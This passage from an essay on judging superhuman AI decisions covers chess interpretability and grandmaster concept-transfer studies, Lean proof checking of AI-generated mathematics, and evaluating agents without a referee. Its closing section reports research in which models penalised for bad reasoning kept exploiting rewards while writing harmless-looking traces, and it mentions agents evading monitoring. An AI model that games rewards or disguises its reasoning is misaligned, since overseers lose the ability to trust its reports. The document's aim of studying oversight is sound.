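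Human concepts may also fit the network badly. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) identified ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of another chess network, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the deeper layers that account for its strength. But the tools are improving. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down more of Leela's internal computation and found tactical considerations that they could confirm by experiment.

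### Teaching the strategy to someone else

If a commentator has found a real strategy in a machine's play, people who learn it should get better at predicting the machine's moves in new positions. A strategic explanation of Deep Blue's random rook move would fail this test, because the move followed no pattern.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, ran such a test with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The researchers first had to extract ideas from AlphaZero without knowing what they were looking for. They compared the line that AlphaZero preferred in a position with inferior lines, and searched for a list of weights v, most of them zero, that satisfied

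v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step. Here z⁺ is the network's internal state along the preferred line and z⁻ its state along an inferior one. Such a v represents something that AlphaZero's choice increases, and the researchers called it a concept. (They reversed the inequality to find things that AlphaZero avoids.)

The researchers tried to teach each candidate to an earlier version of AlphaZero by showing it examples, and this stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They discarded 27.1% of the remainder because patterns in human games explained them too well. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages.

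One of the puzzles shows that a surviving idea can look like a wasted move. The grandmaster developed a bishop with the natural 9.Be3. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5 and retreated the bishop to e3 after Black attacked it with 9...h6. The detour left Black's pawn on h6, where it weakened the king's position. Four moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, but the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn on h6.

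Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
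| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did worse on two and stayed level on three. They gained an average of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If eight gains and two losses produce a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across the concepts must be at least 0.3. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than seven. The gain is still probably real, but the researchers are right to call the study a proof of concept.

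It is less clear whether the grandmasters learned the specific concepts or only learned to look for odd moves. The researchers separated these possibilities for the earlier version of AlphaZero, which improved much less when they taught it with random positions from AlphaZero's games. They ran no such comparison with the grandmasters. A larger study could have half the players study unrelated AlphaZero moves and then test everyone on the same puzzles.

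The test also can't distinguish a strategy from a quirk, because people can learn either one. Someone who knew that Leela's reward in training didn't depend on how quickly it won would have predicted its aimless endgames better. To tell the two apart, evaluators need to measure whether learning the pattern improves people's own results as well as their predictions.

| What people learn from the machine | They predict it better | They get better results |
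|---|---|---|
| A sound strategy | Yes | Yes |
| A quirk | Yes | No |
| A theory about a random fault | No | No |

An evaluator could test a reading of an agent by stopping transcripts just before a decision and asking people what the agent will do next. If people who have heard the theory that the agent evades monitoring predict no better than people who haven't, the theory adds nothing. Measuring results is harder because it requires a reliable way to judge them.

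### What a proof checker settles

Outside games, mathematics has the best independent check on an agent's work. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a program checks that every step follows from the ones before it. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, explains that only a small core of this program needs to be trustworthy and that others can export a proof and check it independently. Anyone who doubts a proof can therefore re-run the check without relying on the company whose model wrote it, an option Kasparov never had with Deep Blue's log.

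On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts from a model it had not released. They present solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on its construction. A proof checker catches this kind of mistake without anyone having to judge whether the model was brilliant or confused, however far the model surpasses its readers. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem this solves a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify every result they use.

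noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns that Lean verifies the statement as written in code, and a person must still judge whether it matches the conjecture in the title. Suppose the intended theorem is that for every number n there is a pair of primes above n that differ by two. If the code says "for some n" instead of "for every n", the primes 3 and 5 are enough to prove it. Lean will accept that proof, which is correct but doesn't establish the intended theorem.

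Readers also need to check for unproved steps. Lean lets an author mark such a step with the word "sorry" and continue, and everything built on that step depends on it. noze reports that the main files of the ten proofs contain no steps marked this way. Anyone can search for the word in seconds, but checking that a formal statement matches the intended theorem requires someone who understands both.

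A proof checker can also help with questions of purpose. If a proof contains a strange intermediate result, readers may wonder whether it is a deep idea or a leftover from a failed attempt. They can delete it and run the checker again. If the proof still passes, the result was unnecessary. A failure means that this proof needs the result, although a simpler proof might not.

The proof checker does not explain why the proof works or whether the theorem matters. *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (Axios, 2026) reports that human mathematicians at the start-up Axiom still write an explanation to accompany each machine-checked proof. Mathematicians who advised OpenAI on its October release similarly called it "The beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

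### Tasks without a referee

Much of the work people want to give agents offers no independent way to check their decisions. For example, nobody can run the same hospital for the same ten years under two different plans and compare the results. Evaluators can still measure their own reliability by planting known faults and aims in copies of an agent, then seeing how often colleagues identify them. This gives an error rate that the famous chess cases can't provide, though planted faults may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

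Without a referee, the cost of each mistake matters more. Suppose an agent with an excellent record proposes a strange change to a hospital's supply system. The managers think there is a 90% chance that the proposal is sound. A sound change would gain 10 units of value and a faulty one would lose 200. Adopting it at once is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11,

so the managers should refuse, although they believe the agent is probably right. Now suppose a small trial costs 2 units and catches 80% of faults before they do harm. Running the trial first is worth

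0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 200 − 2 = +3.

Over-reading is the more harmful mistake in this example because it means adopting a fault after mistaking it for a deep plan. An evaluator should therefore want strong evidence before acting on an agent's strange advice. When an evaluator suspects bad motives, under-reading is usually more harmful, so weak evidence is enough to justify precautions.

As a precaution, an evaluator can restrict the agent's access, which is somewhat inconvenient but can be reversed if the suspicion proves wrong. Training the agent to stop writing suspicious reasoning is riskier. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* summarises work by Baker and colleagues, who found that models penalised for bad reasoning kept exploiting their rewards while writing harmless-looking text. An evaluator who did this on a mistaken suspicion would gain nothing and would make the agent's written reasoning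 less useful for judging the next incident.
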